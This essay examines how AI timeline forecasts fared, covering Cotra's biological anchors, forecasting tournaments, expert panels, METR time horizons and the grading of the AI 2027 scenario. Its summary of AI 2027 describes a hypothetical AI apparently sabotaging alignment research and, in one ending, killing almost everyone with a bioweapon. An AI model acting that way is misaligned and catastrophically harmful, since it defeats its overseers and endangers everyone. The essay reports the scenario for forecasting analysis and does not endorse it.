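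Alexander blames the forecast's failure on its estimate of algorithmic progress. That was the largest error, but he makes the other inputs sound more accurate than they were. Cotra's rates for price and spending together imply that computation grows 1.9 times a year, about half of Epoch's 3.6. Correcting that alone brings the date forward by 13 years, compared with 15 for correcting algorithmic progress alone. Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6 times a year in total, but Cotra's long-run rates give 2.4. He may have mistakenly used Epoch's figure for computation alone, which is also 3.6.

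To explain why Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was so low, Alexander points to later research showing that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 researchers had already made the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra also chose to slow the rate further, but this explains only part of the error, since the unadjusted figure would still have given a forecast of 2043.

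She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time, though his main complaint was that the model depended on computation continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for this rate and for the price trend. That criticism holds up well, because a range wide enough to include 3x would have given much more probability to the early 2030s, even with the same central guess.

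The rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. Recent estimates run from about 3x a year to about 6x, and some are as high as 16–60x. In the ten-orders example, 6x would close the gap in about 10 years and 16–60x in 5 to 7. But the highest rates fit badly with Cotra's anchors. If algorithms had improved 60 times a year since 2020, developers could have afforded the medium-horizon requirement by about 2025, yet the economy hasn't started growing at 30% a year. Progress may have been slower for part of the period, or these figures may measure something narrower than progress towards transformative AI. If neither is true, the anchor is too low.

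### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on extinction risk from AI, had rejected the whole approach before anyone could check the inputs. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. From the trend in computer hardware, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

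Yudkowsky's explanation is that the arrival date depends on hardware, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power but know almost nothing about the other two factors, and ignorance of any one factor is enough to ruin the forecast.

He also doubts that the brain shows how much computation is needed for intelligence. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel many things that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. By his estimate, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Someone who understood minds well enough could therefore build one with less computing power than a brain uses. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

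Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), arguing that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions that Cotra did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky explains that he found the method useful for setting limits on the date, not for picking a year. On that reading, the arrival of transformative AI in the 2030s would not count against the method. But a loose limit is much less informative than a forecast, and many people seem to have relied on the report for their dates. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which the report was the second most common source of people's timelines, after their own reasoning.

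### The argument over the outcome

Alexander accepts that the anchors were doubtful but thinks this mattered little. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

Critics replied in 2026 that averaging helps only when the estimates are scattered around the right answer. If a rough calculation has five factors and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly offset each other and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one factor has no connection to reality, the result is unreliable however good the other four are. The critics took an anchor based largely on worm brains as a sign that Cotra's method had failed, so they saw no reason to trust its middle estimates either.

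They are right that the cancelling proves nothing, since two bad guesses can have a sensible average. The choice of anchor also mattered more than Alexander suggests. Going from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon one adds seven orders of magnitude to the computation required, which takes 18 years at Cotra's growth rates and seven years at Epoch's. When effective computation grows faster, a forecaster can know the requirement less precisely, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's objection.

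Alexander also claims that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because existing models can do tasks that take people an hour or more and still aren't AGI. This seems mistaken, because Cotra's horizon describes the examples used in training, and she expected some skills learned on short examples to carry over to longer tasks. If models that learned largely from short examples can do hour-long tasks, that would, if anything, support the anchor. At Epoch's rates, developers would reach the short-horizon median around 2028, so a better test of the anchor should come soon.

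Another dispute is over whether AI has changed in a way the model could not capture. Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough that would not look like steady algorithmic progress, but Alexander sees none so far. He thinks the main candidate, letting models do more computation before they answer, had too small an effect to explain the error. The critics say this extra computation is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. Others point out that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far the extra computation can replace larger training runs. The disagreement is partly over how big a change must be to count as a breakthrough.

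Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median of about 2030. His critics object that her model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, so the result depends mainly on the user's intuition. Kokotajlo agrees that intuition matters but says that working with the model changed his. The model did at least make the disagreement specific, because other people could question the input for algorithmic progress and later compare it with data.

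Yudkowsky can fairly claim that he got the direction right. Within a year of his essay, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, and most forecasters have since moved the same way. Her least accurate input also concerned the growth of knowledge, one of the things he said nobody could extrapolate. (He has since suggested that social pressure shaped her result.) But her error doesn't establish his stronger claim that such a calculation gives almost no information about the date. Researchers could measure algorithmic progress, and by 2022 some had already found a faster rate than she had assumed.

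Cotra's defenders can cite her expectation that larger training runs would keep producing better AI and her forecast of a huge rise in spending, but they can't yet claim that the corrected model works. Alexander's evidence for it is that its estimate of 2030 matches what many people now expect, and those people could be wrong. If AI that is transformative by her original economic standard arrives in 2031, the 10% probability she gave for that year will score badly. If it arrives in 2045, her 2020 median of 2052 will have been closer than the corrected model's 2030.

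## Forecasting tournaments checked against results

Nobody can yet score a forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2050, but many forecasters have also answered questions about the next few years. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers fix the wording and deadline of each question and participants state probabilities, so anyone can later check the forecasts against what happened. Many AI questions are about *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare models.

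### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, an online forecasting platform, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. Two of these were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third tested whether models could recognise what was happening in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

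At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how high this was, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model reached 50.3% in 2022. He recalls in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions.

Hypermind's interface may explain a little of the error. In the comments on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, a participant recalled that it limited how wide a distribution he could enter. He thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt later suspected that his recruits weren't especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried hard enough. But he had also consulted forecasters who specialised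 in AI, and the results surprised them too.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake on the altered images, expecting more progress than developers achieved. Steinhardt found the combination worrying because it suggested that models' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to human extinction. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

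Forecasting Research Institute staff designed a four-stage process to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next they worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally they read another team's forecasts and arguments.

The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions about 2024, but not on questions about 2100. For the distant questions, they tried paying bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute hopes to learn whether people who are good at these tasks are also good at long-range forecasting.

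According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The median forecast of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI experts.

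The institute notes that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratios were similar, however, with the experts' estimate of extinction risk about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how readily to expect extinction from any cause, and only some of it about AI.

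The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers were probably more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues.

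Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Several blamed the format. They debated in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and mostly knew their teammates only by anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Many of the arguments may never have been properly considered, so the tournament is weak evidence that the two sides can't persuade each other.

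Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction risk. This is weak support for sceptics, because knowing what a group believes is only useful if the group is roughly right, and most of this group was wrong in the same direction on AI progress.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI.

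| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score for the question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955. The experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of (0.086 − 1)², or 0.835. Lower scores are better, and someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

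Those two scores look almost equally bad, but the experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability. They also gave more to each of the other three results, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so a single correct hunch about those models would have been enough to put the experts ahead on every question. The combined ratio is therefore weaker evidence of a better understanding of AI progress than it would be if the questions were independent.

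By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

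On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known more, but people who work on a technology may also tend to expect a lot from it, and in 2022 that tendency happened to give better answers about AI. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

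### Simple rules and medians

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. On average, though, individual participants did not beat two simple forecasting rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

Forecasting Research Institute researchers explain that these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 2%. If it doesn't happen, the no-change rule scores a perfect 0, while a forecaster who said 2% scores 0.0004. The rule stays slightly ahead on such questions until one of the events happens, when it scores 1 on that question, the worst possible score. The rule also gives human extinction no chance at all, and nobody would be alive to score that forecast as wrong.

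Assuming no change would have been a poor way to forecast scores on MATH, where the best score had risen from about 7% to 50% in roughly a year. A rule can do well on average over 38 questions and still fail on the few that matter most for AI risk, so the finding doesn't mean that people should forecast AI by assuming no change.

Trend extrapolation is more promising. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report by Grace's team on the 2016 survey, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. It also says that individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but that progress in areas such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over the long run. Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extrapolate. Cotra used a measured trend in algorithmic progress, but it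 came from a task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

The other simple correction is to take the median of many forecasts. In the XPT, medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. They probably did slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when people make different mistakes. If five people forecast 40, 55, 70, 85 and 95 and the result is 72, the median of 70 is almost right, although two of the five were more than 20 points off. If they forecast 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 and the result is again 72, the median of 40 is far too low. The median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI in 2022.

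### Whom the results favour

Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. The institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines. If the same skill carried over to forecasting extinction, the most accurate participants should have tended towards one view of the risk, but they didn't. This weakens the common argument that the superforecasters' record supports their low figures. The worried experts can't claim much support either, because someone can be right about a mathematics benchmark and still be wrong about whether people would lose control of an advanced system.

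The finding is also less informative than it sounds, because there were few AI questions and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI had also made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. Where their forecasts for 2024 matched, the events of 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100.

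A commenter on the institute's announcement offered some contrary evidence. Samotsvety (a group of skilled forecasters), Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford had done well in consecutive annual contests, and all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that members of the same community may influence each other's views.

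It seems most reasonable to decide whose forecasts to trust separately for each step in the argument about AI risk. The XPT gives some reason to prefer the AI experts' forecasts of how fast AI will improve over the superforecasters', but very little reason to prefer either group's forecasts of alignment or harm. Anyone who lowered their estimate of AI risk because superforecasters expected slow progress should probably raise it again, because progress was faster than they expected.

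To find questions that would separate the two sides, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, some of whom gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and others 0.12%. It asked them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. The next XPT questions also resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

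### A survey of people who expected rapid progress

The XPT participants, who mostly expected too little from AI, can be compared with people who already expected a lot. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 respondents. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

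| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
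| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The OSWorld forecast was almost 13 points below the corrected result of 72.6%. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close before the correction, when the result stood at 66.3%.

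Some of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. Many forecasters answered before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Their median forecast was well below the final result, while the median of those who answered afterwards was somewhat above it. The combined median was almost exactly right.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Many respondents argued that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others just said that the tasks were hard, without checking how quickly scores were already rising.

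The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, from August 2024. Revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, and many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and result. The main error was underestimating growth, since revenue rose to about 4.8 times its earlier level. People who expected AI to progress quickly still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

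Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. A few expected more than 5% to do so, because of job losses or fears about safety. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents picked a round number like 1% or 2% without much thought.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, a model's ability to act and improve itself without people. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three levels. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

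Epoch AI says the median forecaster expected the first two increases. The Brier scores were 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for the weapons category. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

A model could get a high rating on the weapons question either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. Many respondents doubted that models could do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. Separate research on biological *uplift*, the extra ability that AI gives a person, has found that superforecasters and biologists similarly underestimated it.

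Participants could also give 80% intervals. Between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% did for revenue. Everyone's interval for a question is checked against the same result, so these figures mostly show which results were surprising and are weaker evidence of how well people judge their own uncertainty.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. This resembles the XPT finding, and Epoch AI's explanation probably applies to both. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect scores to rise quickly but don't think high scores bring HLMI much closer. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle how much closer high scores bring HLMI.

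### The first results from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to get answers more often. The institute is asking the same large panel a new set of questions about once a month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts (among them computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

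Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panel median can hide very different opinions.

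The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's September 2026 claim about those equations, it could resolve the forecast long before 2040.

In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 result will therefore be at least that high, and the score forecast for 2030 came about five years early.

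A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The panel's forecast was clearly too low, but on a test this small an ordinary improvement can look like a large one.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes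 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The public's forecast was therefore already too low. The experts' forecast could still turn out right, but only if the record, which had just doubled, rises by no more than about 10% in the rest of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a forecast of METR's 50% time horizon in January 2026. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March it already seemed clearly too conservative.

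Experts and superforecasters on the panel both raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. The forecasts use a ten-point scale, where 7 is the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. Over nine months, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts. In 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

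Experts and superforecasters still place AGI far in the future. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

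An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive. The answers were also misunderstood as probabilities, which matters for anyone quoting the panel. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think there is no chance that a majority will choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, as readers acknowledged under its *Introducing LEAP*.

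### When AI would match the forecasters

Forecasters have also disagreed about when AI would match them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its set of questions about real events.

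That was sooner than even Cowen had predicted. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he doubted language models were the right tool for forecasting. He now thinks they forecast almost as well as the best people, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

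A December 2026 result supports the view that AI systems forecast about as well as professionals, but not that they are clearly better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

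The AI team trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Extrapolating from the four early seasons would have wrongly predicted that the gap would keep growing, and nothing in those results indicated how quickly it would close. The comparison is rough because each season has different questions.

Wilson's results also show that adding more forecasters to a team doesn't help if most of them are bad. The ten best AI systems together almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems trailed by about 12 points per question.

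AI systems could eventually provide cheap, frequent estimates of the risks that the XPT participants argued about. But most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup are about whether something will happen, while most steps in a forecast of AI risk are about what would follow if something else happened first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually. They thought it was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

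## The AI 2027 scenario and correction by measured pace

Most tournament questions stand alone, so a forecaster who gets one wrong doesn't learn how far to move a forecast for 2030. A dated scenario links early predictions to later ones. Forecasters who describe what will happen in 2025 and 2026 on the way to some result in 2027 can check the early part, measure how far events are behind or ahead of schedule, and move the later dates to match.

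*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The scenario's stated goal was to predict accurately, so it included many figures that events could prove wrong.

Eli Lifland, another author, summarises the plot in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Until the end of 2026, AI mainly gets better at writing software and so speeds up AI research. In early 2027 it comes close to doing all the coding, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI then improves AI, and within about a year the company has a superintelligence. The company's staff notice signs of misalignment, such as apparent sabotage of alignment research, and a committee of officials and people from the company votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they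 race on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and narrowly succeed at alignment. The authors also tried to write a hopeful ending in which alignment took much longer, but couldn't find political events for it that seemed realistic.

### How the pace multiplier works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate the speed of events relative to the scenario and adjust the timing of the rest of the forecast. A speed of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

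OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI took six months, until October. The multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. For a benchmark, the calculation uses points instead of months. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so the multiplier is about 0.19.

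In February 2026 the group put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 to match the measured pace gives 32 to 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

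### What the gradings found

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the group doubted that anyone had done a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the scenario started from an estimate for early 2025 that the group later lowered.

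The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. It sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gives 58–66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group used categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and it didn't want one subject to count for almost half the grade. That seems reasonable, because the authors were much less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much companies would buy, but the choice changes the dates considerably.

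| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates leave out the allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff.

A mistake in a graph had a similar effect. The authors had shared a curve showing how the length of coding tasks that AI could complete would grow, but it didn't represent their model well. AI was progressing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve and 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which full coding automation arrives in March 2027. The 1.04 figure is more useful for correcting the model, but the 0.66 figure seems fairer for judging the authors' public record, since readers saw the graph.

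Many of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The AI Futures Project concedes that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

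Over the summer of 2026 the estimated pace rose to about 75%, and the August grading gave a range of roughly 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the list of predictions, since the AI Futures Project had by then dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and some older forecasts of computing power. It also reported two clear misses. The scenario expected China to merge its AI companies' projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The survey that the authors had chosen to measure public concern about AI also showed no increase. They called the forecast of public concern their biggest error, though they suspected that the survey was a poor measure.

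### What METR's time horizons measure

Much of the disagreement about these dates centers on one set of measurements. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80% for a stricter measure.

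Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought models might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not jumped.

The AI Futures Project uses these measurements to predict when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters must estimate how fast the horizon is doubling and how long it must be before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's revised figures and new models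 showed a faster trend. He also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Together, the two changes shorten the projected wait by about two years. If the horizon doubles steadily from the record at the time, 1.5 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon would be about five and a half years away at the old rate, and a one-year horizon would be about three and a half years away at the new one. Only the change in the doubling time came directly from measurements.

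Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the one-year horizon in a little over two years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this uncertainty among the method's "huge weaknesses", along with doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to full coding automation.

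An accelerating curve is also hard to check from its early part, so being on pace in February was weak evidence that AI would stay on pace. AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the model run that reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks.

Even an accurate horizon may be a poor measure of AI's ability to do ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark them right or wrong. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied.

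METR itself has found that AI can help less than people think. In a randomised controlled trial, it let experienced open-source developers use early-2025 AI tools on some of their tasks and not on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them time. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the trial inspired a hackathon with more than 100 programmers, which METR helped run to see how much AI speeds up projects started from scratch. In a later study, METR found that AI made developers 4% to 20% faster. It thought this estimate was probably too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

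Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for themselves, averaging about 4x in an April 2026 survey. The trial is a good reason to distrust such answers, but it tested much weaker tools, so it can't show how large the error was by 2026.

### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of its authors' past forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 forecasts are derived by applying the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported at the time.

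| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – | None; inferred from his 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – | None; inferred from his 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | None |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland assumed that people in AI were biased towards early dates |
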